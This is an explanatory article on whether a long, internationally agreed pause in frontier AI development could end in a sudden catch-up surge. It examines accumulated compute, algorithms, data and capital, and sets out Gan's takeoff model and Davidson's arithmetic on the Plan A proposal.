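# The sudden collapse of a long AI pause and the catch-up surge that may follow

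## What is the argument that a long pause can end in a jump?

A pause in artificial intelligence (AI) development is a halt, by agreement, law or company decision, on training or developing AI systems more capable than existing ones. One objection to a long pause is that it stops only some of the drivers of AI progress. Factories keep making chips, and researchers keep finding better methods. If the halt then breaks down, developers can use several years of accumulated chips and methods at once, and AI systems may improve faster than they would have without a pause. Some writers conclude that a long pause that collapses could leave the world worse off than a shorter one. Others think the safety work done during the pause would more than make up for the jump.

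### Compute, takeoff and the kinds of pause

The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems that exist, and frontier training is the work of producing a more capable one. Its two main inputs are compute and algorithmic progress. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems. According to measurements cited in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI slowdowns, training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which get more capability out of the same compute.

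A laboratory can use the same chips to serve customers, do research that makes its systems more capable, or do safety research, which includes alignment (making systems pursue the goals their developers intend). A ban on training therefore need not leave any chips idle, because the laboratory can use them to serve customers until the ban ends and then return them to training. Compute overhang is computing power that nobody is using to advance capabilities but that developers could quickly turn to that use. Algorithm overhang is the corresponding stock of methods that researchers know about but do not use.

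Much of AI research is programming, and AI systems do a growing part of it. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to surpassing top human experts at almost everything. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), uses a year and a half as its example of how long takeoff would last at full speed. A takeoff that AI systems drive themselves, by speeding up the research that produces their successors, is called an intelligence explosion, a term the philosopher Toby Ord traces to I. J. Good in 1965. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord finds that this feedback loop might produce an explosion under certain conditions, but that its most extreme mathematical form, growth that heads for infinity at a finite date, is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest.

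How long a pause can last depends on who takes part. A company that stops on its own can hold out only as long as its lead lasts, because its rivals carry on. A country can stop all its companies by law. The AI Futures Project describes a simple way to do this, in which the government requires companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. A national pause can hold out only until a foreign rival catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works through a scenario in which the rival is six months behind and needs about twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. It takes longer than six months because the rival makes much of its progress by picking up the leader's methods, and there is less to pick up as the gap closes.

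An international pause lifts that limit, provided that the parties can check on one another. The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China strike a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, so that AI far beyond human ability arrives in 2040 rather than within a few years. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains how the two governments would track chips. Manufacturers would sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides would audit them. Most existing chips sit in giant data centres, which are hard to hide, and inspectors would trace the others through manufacturers' customer records. The project thinks it could find 98.5 percent of all existing chips. A pause of many years would almost have to be international, so the argument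 about long pauses is mostly about treaties.

### Where the idea comes from

"Overhang" originally referred to hardware being ready before the software, without any pause in development. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed a "hardware overhang" among the reasons a takeoff might be fast. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term in that sense, describing a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time anyone writes the software for one. A large number of systems would then probably follow soon after the first. The idea seems to be older than the book, since LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* page lists a 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. In an early discussion, *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, one reader objected that developers had probably used up any such overhang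 already, and that it could happen only once in any case.

A pause changes that last point, because it can build up a new overhang. The meaning of "overhang" shifted accordingly, though not for everyone. *Taboo “compute overhang”* describes asking friends what "hardware overhang" meant and getting several answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post suggests a more useful definition, close to the one that matters for a pause: there is a compute overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

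The argument in its present form was familiar by 2023. That year the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their largest systems for six months, and thousands of people signed it. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism then hosted a written debate on pausing. Scott Alexander summarised it, and reported that many of the participants had signed the letter but none would defend a plain six-month halt. One reason he gave was that companies would probably need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway, so the halt might delay nothing. Another was that less careful developers, and China, would catch up. He also wrote that hardware would keep improving during the halt and research on methods would slow only slightly, so companies would rush to use half a year of progress at once when it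 ended. Alexander thought the extra time for alignment research was a real benefit, but that a halt at an arbitrary moment was a poor way to get it.

Most of the debaters preferred other options. Some wanted a short halt just before systems become dangerous, when alignment researchers would have the best models to study. Others wanted a halt until a regulator is in place, or a complete stop. Among the opponents, Nora Belrose held that safety research depends on feedback from advanced models, and Matthew Barnett feared that an indefinite pause would collapse and release the overhang. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, another contribution to the debate, made an argument similar to Bostrom's. If a pause holds back software efficiency while hardware accumulates, developers can run more AI researchers at the start of takeoff, which raises its top speed.

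In 2026 the debate moved from forums to the AI laboratories. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier", and the AI Futures Project proposed American legislation within about a week. In September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued that slower capability gains could allow an extra year or two for alignment and testing, as Gan reports in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. OpenAI says in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace. The old objection that a long pause can end in a jump returned with these proposals. Gan notes that Bostrom now counts a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire, and that the AI Futures Project itself warns of a very fast takeoff if an international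 agreement ends with a lot of compute unused. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, likened Plan A's spare chips and banned algorithms to tinder that could catch fire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists Curt Tigges as another critic with the same worry.

### The five premises

These writers do not all mean the same thing by the objection, and some would accept only part of it. The full objection has five premises.

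1. The inputs to AI development keep growing during the halt.
2. The halt ends suddenly.
3. Developers can use the accumulated inputs quickly.
4. A fast rise in capabilities is more dangerous than a slow one.
5. The added danger grows with the length of the halt, and outweighs what the extra time bought.

The first three are enough to show that a catch-up surge occurs, that is, a period in which capabilities rise faster than they would have risen from the same level without the pause. Both of Gan's papers use an equation that makes this easy to see:

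pace of progress = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

F is the capability of the best existing system, and φ(F) is the productivity of research done with the help of a system that capable. Research capacity is (xK)^ε, where K is total compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and ε represents diminishing returns. Gan sets ε at one half, so four times the compute gives twice the pace.

During a halt, x is zero and F stays constant, while K keeps growing (premise 1). Then x jumps back to its old value (premise 2). If the laboratory can use the larger K at once (premise 3), it restarts from the same F at a faster pace. With compute doubling every six months, a six-month halt of the kind discussed in 2023 raises the pace at restart by about 40 percent. A one-year halt doubles it, and a four-year halt multiplies it by sixteen. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts, since Gan's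 inputs are assumptions and compute might grow more slowly under a long ban. But because the effect grows with the length of the halt, an argument that carried only modest weight against a six-month pause looks more serious against one of several years.

Premise 3 is the least secure of the three. In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts considers two simple models of what happens when a laboratory resumes work. In one, the laboratory catches up to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, it continues at its old rate, so a one-year pause delays everything by a year. AI Impacts expects the truth to lie somewhere in between but does not claim to know where. One reason to expect less than full catch-up is that laboratories learn from each training run how to do the next. Another is that stronger systems bring in revenue, investment and staff, which a paused laboratory would have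 missed.

A surge may still be harmless. Premise 4 links speed to danger, and whether it holds depends on where the danger comes from. Gan separates state hazard, the monthly chance of catastrophe from having a system of a given capability in the world, from step hazard, the chance of catastrophe from advancing to a more capable one. In his model, step hazard depends on how far capabilities advance, not how fast. A laboratory that catches up quickly therefore faces no extra step hazard, and it spends fewer months exposed to the state hazard of each level it passes. On those assumptions, premise 4 is false. Gan says so, and adds that the overhang worry rests on the possibility that hazard rises more than in proportion to speed.

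If premise 4 is true, the years after a collapse are more dangerous than the same climb at an ordinary pace would have been. Concluding that the pause was too long also requires premise 5, which joins two claims, and the first can be true without the second. Each year of the halt might make a surge more dangerous and still add more protection than danger, because safety knowledge, the stock of methods for aligning, understanding and testing AI systems, can also grow while capabilities stand still. Comparing a three-year pause with a six-year one means weighing what the extra three years add to the surge against what they add to safety knowledge.

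Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion applies only to pauses that collapse. AI Impacts points out that if a limit on training is stable and nobody can evade it, the overhang does not matter, since developers never get to use it. A government deciding whether to begin a pause must therefore also estimate how likely the pause is to hold. The compute growth that enlarges a surge may also help cause the collapse. Gan shows in *Agreements Have a Clock* that this growth shortens the response window, the time a party to a pause has to act after a rival secretly restarts and before the rival's gain is decisive. In his example, the follower could catch a halted leader in twelve months at the start of the pause, and in less than six months after two years.

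### How a halt ends, and how far a surge goes

A collapse is an unplanned, sudden end to a pause. AI Impacts lists several ways a limit on training might suddenly disappear: a court finds it illegal, a government repeals it in alarm at foreign progress, or it expires and nobody renews it. The court ruling is a collapse. A known expiry date is closer to a scheduled restart, such as the one in Plan A, which (in Gan's summary) halts frontier development in 2035 and resumes it in 2040. But Premise 2 requires only that the pause end suddenly, so a scheduled restart that removes every limit at once also satisfies it. The surge could be just as steep, though companies and regulators would have a date to prepare for.

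If a pause is relaxed gradually, x does not jump. The AI Futures Project treats a full halt as a stopgap, to be followed by rules under which a company gives, for instance, 70 percent of its compute to customers, 25 percent to published safety research and 5 percent to capability research. Gan takes 50 percent as the usual share for capability research. By his equation, a laboratory limited to 5 percent after a one-year halt would progress at a little under two thirds of its old pace, even with four times the compute. The overhang would exist, but there would be no surge as long as the rule held.

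Surges also differ in how far they go. After a pause, a laboratory can progress faster than it used to and still be behind where it would have been without the pause. In Gan's model, a twelve-month halt at the very start of an eighteen-month takeoff moves the end of the takeoff from month 18 to about month 23. Once work resumes, the takeoff lasts about eleven months instead of eighteen, but the laboratory never has a stronger system than it would have had by the same date without the halt. If a surge at most returns to the old trend, the only objections to it are that progress is too fast and leaves too little time to learn from weaker systems. To pass the old trend, developers would need something at the restart that uninterrupted development would not have given them, such as governments that are now racing and put far more of the compute into capability research than companies ever did.

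## What builds up while AI development is halted?

Most inputs to frontier AI work have other uses, so people would keep producing them during a halt. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) splits ordinary progress into three factors. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these multiply to roughly a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for the quality of the methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives similar figures: each year, the compute used for the largest training runs grows about 5 times, algorithmic efficiency 2 to 6 times, and the size of training datasets 2.5 times.

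If a two-year halt slowed none of these factors, a hundred times as much effective compute would be available at the end of it. But a halt would probably slow all of them, some much more than others.

### Chips and the data centres that hold them

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit. It also finds that the world's stock tripled during the year. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company's computing power grew faster than this capacity, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more per watt. The computing power of the world's largest data centre grows by a factor of 3.3 each year, according to *Largest AI Data Center*.

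Some of the growth during a halt would come from orders companies had already placed. Epoch AI assumes that chips take one or two quarters to go from sale to operation, so probably only 12 to 16 million of those 20 million were running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. A halt would therefore begin with many chips in transit and many buildings half finished, and the owners would have reasons to finish the buildings. The five best-resourced frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest likely goes to smaller developers and to uses such as recommendation systems and video generation.

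This also means that a laboratory could expand after a halt by more than its own stock had grown. OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and a few companies control the rest. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts the share of five large cloud companies at 71 percent. Laboratories can rent very large blocks of compute from other companies. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that belongs to its rival xAI. Installed chips can be switched to frontier training faster than any other physical stock. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how states could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that a state expecting a global ban might stockpile chips before the ban starts.

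Chip designs and factories matter on a longer timescale. Barnett notes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Under a ban on training, chipmakers could still sell to companies that run existing systems, and they would keep improving their products. AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. A better design would not help a laboratory on the day a halt collapses, because the chips still have to be manufactured and installed, but it would make compute grow faster in the following years.

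### Would investors keep paying?

Most of the growth in compute comes from rising budgets, the factor a halt is most likely to reduce. Spending on AI chips and data centres will approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, by Epoch AI's count, or almost 1 percent of world output. It already takes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction, and their budgets have been growing by about 70 percent a year. Companies are unlikely to keep that up if the law forbids the stronger systems they hoped to sell. A halt of several years would be a major obstacle to deploying models, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that even minor obstacles will slow revenue growth, and with it further scaling, if progress still depends on more compute.

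A halt in development would not remove the market for existing AI systems. Demand in 2026 has pushed up the price of renting AI chips by about 30 percent, so owners could keep many of their chips in paid use while nobody trained new systems. Investment would then fall below its trend but not stop.

An overhang builds up even when investment is flat, but it is far smaller than the old trend implies. Suppose companies hold their spending at the level of 2025, when the world added about 13 million H100-equivalents, and chips keep getting 30 percent more cost-effective each year. After a four-year halt, the stock of chips would be about six times its size at the end of 2025, if none wore out. Under the old trend, with compute doubling every six months, it would be 256 times that size. Under Gan's equation, laboratories would restart at about 2.5 times their old pace instead of sixteen times.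 If spending fell by half, they would restart at about 1.9 times their old pace.

A halt beginning in the late 2020s might interrupt a compute boom that was about to slow anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI calculates that once they can no longer do that, fourfold growth would require spending to more than double every year, which is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

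Unspent money also builds up during a halt. A cloud company that stops building keeps its profits and could spend them quickly when the ban ends. It would still need months to get working chips and perhaps two years to build a new data centre, with every other buyer ordering from the same few factories. It could use the money faster by outbidding other tenants for chips that are already running. AI Impacts also cautions that a sudden jump to a training run much larger than any before it might waste most of the extra compute.

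### How fast do methods improve?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Published estimates range from about threefold to about sixtyfold, partly because they measure different things.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that among models built to the same recipe, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

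C = k log F + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute (not the F of Gan's equation), k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the recipe. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This factor is uncertain because the researchers could estimate k from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Depending on the family, the factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50.

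By the same rough calculation, if a freeze held the size of training runs constant, better methods alone would still raise capability by about 0.3 units a year. The frontier as a whole has been rising by 0.55 units a year. On the central estimate, more than half of recent progress therefore did not depend on larger runs, provided researchers could have found the same methods without them.

The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting AI development. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that level with little compute. The compute needed falls sixteenfold each year on the median line and nearly sixtyfold on a weighted average. Estimates for single levels range from about twofold to about 30,000-fold,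 which one commenter called a sign of an unreliable method. The commenter also pointed out that developers are more likely to have tuned recent models to the tests. Overall, MIRI expects a twentyfold fall each year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

MIRI measures catch-up, the falling cost of training a model to a level that another model has already reached. A follower can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a stronger one, but the leader has no stronger model to use. During a pause, a government can use the catch-up rate to estimate how soon a small hidden cluster could match the best existing system. The rate is less useful for estimating how much further the leading laboratories could advance on the day the pause collapsed.

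Lower estimates of algorithmic progress are probably the better guide here. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions falls about 3.2-fold a year, close to older estimates for the first stage of training. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes frontier advances mainly to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while methods shared across the industry added a factor of only 7.5. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates and gives a higher best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Even a threefold yearly rate would compound to a factor of 81 over a four-year halt, so it matters a great deal whether progress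 would continue at that rate during a halt.

### Can researchers find better methods without larger experiments?

Algorithmic progress might not survive a halt, partly because many past gains depended on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) starts from an earlier estimate that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed the main innovations from a small language model one at a time and measured how much efficiency was lost. Together, the innovations accounted for less than a factor of ten. The researchers also compared the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with size, from about 8 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a better one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they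 attribute 88 percent of the gains they can reconstruct (counted in logarithms) to two changes that help far more in large runs: the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data.

Epoch AI points out that the experiments stop five orders of magnitude below the scale they are meant to explain, and that they leave out most of the gains from better data and from the later stages of training. If the finding holds, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new ideas came from two old ideas that became more effective as compute grew. A freeze on training runs would then slow algorithmic progress sharply.

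A collapse could still do harm. Cunningham and colleagues model an extreme version of scale-dependence, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of methods and T is the training compute. If both start at 1 and a halt holds T there, capability stays at 1 however good the methods become. Suppose A rises to 4 on paper during the halt. If the halt then collapses and T jumps to 4, capability rises to 16. It would have risen only to 4 if methods had not improved. Methods that need scale therefore add nothing to capability during the pause, but they make the jump bigger when it ends.

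For that to happen, somebody has to discover the methods while large runs are illegal, and finding some of them may require large experiments. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Epoch AI said that many ideas that look good at small scale disappoint at large scale. Training a model to reason step by step would probably have been wasted effort on GPT-2, OpenAI's small 2019 model, yet it became one of the main sources of progress a few years later. During a long halt, a laboratory could collect hundreds of promising ideas without knowing which work at large scale, and it would have to spend the first months after a collapse testing them.

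According to the efficiency-overhang argument, however, a limit on compute could make research more productive. While compute doubles every six months, researchers gain most by working out how to use the next doubling, and they have little reason to look for methods that get twice as much from existing chips. If the doublings stopped, that search would become worthwhile. If some of the new methods also worked at larger scale, a collapse would release them together with the stored chips, and the world might end up with more capable systems for a given amount of compute than it would have had without the halt. Cunningham and colleagues give this argument some support from economics. The industry may have found methods that suit large runs because it was planning large runs, and under a long-term limit it might learn to make better use of small ones, as university laboratories already do.

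It is doubtful that such methods would carry over to large runs. Researchers who no longer need a method to scale will pick easy gains that do not scale. A contributor to the discussion of *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that compute shortages push people into hand-made tweaks without lasting value, and that most past innovations would never have appeared without easy trial and error. AI Impacts is also sceptical, because if laboratories could make much faster progress on methods, it is unclear why they are not doing so already.

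The best real example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company working under American limits on chip exports. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, note that it trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta needed 30.8 million hours on better chips for a model that was no stronger. Much of the saving came from a design that switches on only part of the network for each word, which Sanderson and colleagues class among the methods that work best at large scale. So developers short of chips produced savings that a richer laboratory could use. But the design was years old and came from researchers with no such shortage. Some observers also doubt DeepSeek's figures, and the company still had far more compute than a strict ban would allow. Sanderson and colleagues also tested methods that help at any scale, and the combined gain in their small models was at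 most 3.5-fold.

The evidence suggests that methods would keep improving during a ban on large runs, but much more slowly than the headline rates. How much more slowly depends on what the ban covers. Laboratories already put a large part of their compute into experiments, and a ban on only the largest runs would leave them free to do many medium-sized runs on a growing stock of chips. Barnett concludes that governments would also need some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

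### Data and researchers

Better data may account for more of the measured progress than better algorithms do. Epoch AI leaned towards this view in a February 2026 review, partly because models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments in which a model attempts a task and receives a score. During a ban on training, companies could keep building these environments, and users of existing systems would keep producing records of the systems' mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues think this sort of data is easier to expand than the web text used in the first stage of training, for which better filtering looks like a one-time gain. A laboratory could use a finished dataset in its first training run after the halt.

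Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. During a halt, the quality of that text would reach a limit because the best model available to write it would not improve.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites growth of 110 percent a year in the number of researchers working on AI software. Barnett stresses how few of them could advance the frontier, perhaps so few that a government could not recruit them for a secret programme without somebody noticing. A halt might shrink this group, because people join laboratories and stay partly because of the progress being made there. Those who stayed would get out of practice at very large training runs. If the pause collapsed, people who had moved to products or safety work could return much faster than a company could train new researchers.

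AI systems can do some of this work too, and more chips allow more copies of them to run. If a halt allowed unrestricted use of existing systems, the amount of machine research labour could grow while its quality stayed the same. That labour had clear limits in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by the evaluation group METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements early but more or less stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing results. Extra copies of a system that has stopped finding improvements would add little to the stock of methods, though if the halt began a year or two later, the systems available during it would be better at research.

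### How much of the backlog could a laboratory use?

AI Impacts reduces the question of how large an overhang is, and how much it matters, to four considerations:

1. how far a laboratory that resumes work catches up with the old trend
2. whether the limit ends suddenly or gradually
3. how AI progress feeds further AI progress
4. how bad it is for progress to come late and fast

The second and fourth concern the end of the halt and the danger afterwards. The other two decide how much the stocks are worth.

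AI Impacts proposes a thought experiment in which somebody in 2018 trains a model with as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. If the result had been almost as good as GPT-4, compute was the scarce input, and a laboratory with enough chips can catch up quickly. If it had been far worse, the missing years of research matter and chips alone achieve little. Work by Gundlach and colleagues allows a rough answer. The Transformer already existed in 2018, and the later changes they count are together worth about a tenfold increase in compute. Compute itself grew by several factors of ten over the same period, which favours catch-up. But the count leaves out most of the improvement in data and everything developers do to a model after its first stage of training, so the true gap was larger.

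Third, a paused laboratory misses the research help and data that stronger systems would have supplied, as well as revenue and staff, and this works against catch-up. Cunningham and colleagues estimate very roughly that each one-point rise on a standard capability index has lately made AI research about 9 percent more productive. A laboratory whose systems stay at one level misses those gains, and stored chips do not replace them. AI Impacts mentions an effect in the other direction, which is that a halt also postpones any frightening development that might have made companies or governments slow down.

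### What each kind of pause leaves growing

A ban on large training runs alone leaves the biggest backlog, because chips and methods both accumulate and developers can't combine them. If a government bans only capability research, companies can still use new chips as they arrive to train larger models with known methods. If it caps only the number of chips, companies can apply each new method immediately to the chips they have. In both cases progress slows without stopping, and a smaller backlog builds up. Stopping progress fully without building up a large backlog requires all three measures, and even then existing chips, data and savings remain.

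The table assumes that people obey the rules. Hidden chips or secret research would add to every row.

| Pause type | Installed chips | Designs and factories | Algorithms | Data | Researchers | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | Grow, below trend; barred from frontier training | Grow with demand for existing systems | Grow, but untested at large scale | Grows | Grow slowly or hold steady | Some waits, some goes into running existing systems |
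| Ban on capability research | Grow, and go into larger runs | Grow | Almost flat | Grows from use; little new training material | Shrink or change field | Goes into chips as before |
| Cap on chips | Flat | Designs improve; factories have less reason to expand | Grow, and go into use at once | Grows, and goes into use at once | Grow | Waits or leaves the industry |
| All three | Flat | Designs may improve slowly | Almost flat | Grows from use of existing systems | Shrink or change field | Waits or leaves the industry |

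## How fast would AI advance after the halt ends?

A lab that leaves a halt with four times as many chips will probably not do research four times as fast. Its speed depends on how strongly research responds to extra compute and how much of the work has to wait for things other than compute. Gan's takeoff model, published in November 2026, expresses this relationship in one short formula, which makes it easy to see which assumptions produce the surge.

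### Gan's model, step by step

The model runs from the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all the programming in AI research, to an AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Gan measures capability, F, from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. A laboratory's capability grows at the rate φ(F) × (xK)^ε, the equation given earlier. Total compute, K, doubles every six months with or without a halt, and the elasticity ε is one half, so research capacity doubles every year. At full speed, capability research gets half of the compute, customers get 45 percent and safety research gets 5 percent. Research productivity, φ(F), rises tenfold between the two milestones because better models help researchers more.

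Without a halt, takeoff lasts 18 months. The laboratory takes about 15 months to reach the middle of the scale and about three more to reach the top.

Gan describes these magnitudes as judgements rather than estimates. The 18-month figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The six-month doubling is the best supported because it matches the historical growth of training compute. The elasticity and the tenfold rise in productivity are assumptions.

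To find out how long takeoff lasts after a halt, count research in months of work at the capacity the laboratory had when the halt began. Takeoff requires a fixed amount of this work, W. A laboratory that never got another chip would need W months to finish. One whose capacity doubles every year finishes in 18, so W is its growing capacity added up over those 18 months:

W = (e^(18g) − 1) / g ≈ 31.7, where g = ln 2 / 12

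Here g is the monthly growth rate of research capacity. A halt at the start of takeoff does not change W, because the laboratory restarts from the same F and has the same distance to cover. But after d months its capacity has grown by a factor of e^(gd). It completes takeoff T months after the restart, when its capacity since then adds up to W:

e^(gd) × (e^(gT) − 1) / g = W

Solving for T gives

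T = (1/g) ln[1 + (e^(18g) − 1) e^(−gd)]

The productivity term φ(F) has dropped out, so this result does not depend on the guess that productivity rises tenfold. The term determines which parts of takeoff go slowly and which go quickly, but not how much a halt shortens takeoff overall.

| Length of halt (months) | Research capacity at restart (start of halt = 1) | Months from restart to end of takeoff | Month in which takeoff ends | Delay compared with no halt (months) |
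|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 14.4 | 20.4 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 2 | 11.2 | 23.2 | 5.2 |
| 24 | 4 | 6.5 | 30.5 | 12.5 |
| 36 | 8 | 3.6 | 39.6 | 21.6 |
| 48 | 16 | 1.9 | 49.9 | 31.9 |
| 60 | 32 | 1.0 | 61.0 | 43.0 |

Gan gives 11.2 and 6.5 months as the time a country that secretly broke a pause would need to complete takeoff, which is a related question. The five-year row comes from the same formula. After 60 months the laboratory has 32 times its old capacity, so it does 31.7 months of work in about one month.

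The second half of the capability scale takes three months at full speed, but would take about a week after a five-year halt. The laboratory would start out advancing 32 times as fast as it would have from the same level without the halt, and would still be advancing 12 times as fast at the end.

The five-year halt still delays the end of takeoff by about 43 months, from month 18 to month 61. The laboratory makes up 17 of the 60 months it lost. It could make up at most 18, even if takeoff were instant after the halt, because takeoff would have taken only 18 months without one. However long the halt, the laboratory never gets ahead of where it would have been without it.

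Long halts also postpone the end of takeoff by a larger fraction of their length than short ones do. The first month of a halt adds about 11 days of delay, and the sixtieth adds about 29. On these numbers, someone who cares only about when AI surpasses human experts has no reason to prefer a short halt. The case against a long halt has to rest on how fast AI would advance afterward.

### How much depends on the inputs?

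The formula depends on the elasticity ε and the growth of compute only through their product, g, so halving ε has the same effect as assuming that compute doubles once a year instead of twice. If the ordinary takeoff is still set at 18 months, either change makes takeoff after a five-year halt last about four months instead of one. If ε were 0.7, it would last about ten days. Across that whole range, the delay varies only from 42 to 46 months. Gan's model is therefore much more informative about when takeoff would end than about how fast the last part would go.

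The delay depends on how long takeoff would have lasted without the halt, because a surge can win back more time if takeoff would have been slow. Gan tests a slow case of 36 months, in which a five-year halt shortens takeoff to about 3.4 months and delays its end by about 27 months. Gan also cites AI Futures Project forecasts of takeoff length, with medians of 9 to 18 months but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

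The weakest assumption in the long-halt estimate is probably that compute would grow a thousandfold in five years. If spending stayed flat, compute would grow only about sixfold over a four-year halt, as worked out earlier. Takeoff would then last about ten months after the restart if compute went back to doubling every six months, and about 13 months if it stopped growing, compared with under two months in the table. A surge would still happen, but it would be more like the one the table shows after a one-year halt.

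The figures so far assume that the halt begins at the start of takeoff, but a later start changes them. If a government waits until month 15, the laboratory is already halfway up the scale and three months from the top. By the same equations, a one-year halt at that point shortens the remaining three months to about a month and a half, and a five-year halt shortens them to about three days. Either halt still delays reaching the top by almost its full length, because so little takeoff is left to speed up. But after the five-year halt, the people in charge would have only days between a system roughly halfway up the scale and one that surpasses every human expert.

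In Gan's equation, better methods are part of F, which stays constant during the halt, so the table describes compute overhang alone. A laboratory that could use new methods on the first day after the halt would start from a higher F. If methods stored up during a one-year halt took it straight to the middle of the scale, the rest would take about three and a half months, and takeoff would end in month 15 or 16, earlier than with no halt. For this to happen, researchers would have to discover in one year, without training a stronger model, as much as they would have discovered in 15 months at full speed with increasingly strong models helping them. This seems unlikely, because researchers can judge many methods only at large scale.

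### Davidson's arithmetic on Plan A

Tom Davidson's July 2026 essay for Forethought uses a simpler method and arrives at more alarming numbers. Under Plan A, a deal between the United States and China stops software progress from about 2030 while compute keeps growing. Davidson reports that the plan's supplement projects the stock of compute to rise by about 0.7 factors of ten a year until the early 2030s and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year after that. This comes to about 100 times the compute by 2033 and about 10,000 times by 2040.

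Davidson then uses an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold rise in compute speeds up an intelligence explosion about fivefold. A hundredfold rise is two tenfold rises, so the explosion would go 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. A 10,000-fold rise is four tenfold rises, so it would go 5^4, or about 600, times faster. On this estimate, an intelligence explosion that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks if the deal breaks down in 2033, and less than a day if it breaks down in 2040.

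If research becomes five times as fast with each tenfold rise in compute, the elasticity is about 0.7. With Gan's elasticity of one half, 100 times the compute makes research 10 times as fast, and 10,000 times the compute makes it 100 times as fast. The year-long explosion would then take about five weeks in 2033 and about four days in 2040.

| Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up at fivefold per tenfold | A one-year explosion then takes | Speed-up at an elasticity of one half | A one-year explosion then takes |
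|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times (2033) | 25 | about 2 weeks | 10 | about 5 weeks |
| 10,000 times (2040) | about 600 | about 15 hours | 100 | about 4 days |

A small disagreement about the elasticity leads to a sixfold difference in estimated speed once compute has grown 10,000-fold. Uncertainty about compute growth after 2034 adds almost as much. Using the low or high end of the range for compute growth, instead of the middle, changes the estimate of 600 to about 240 or about 1,600.

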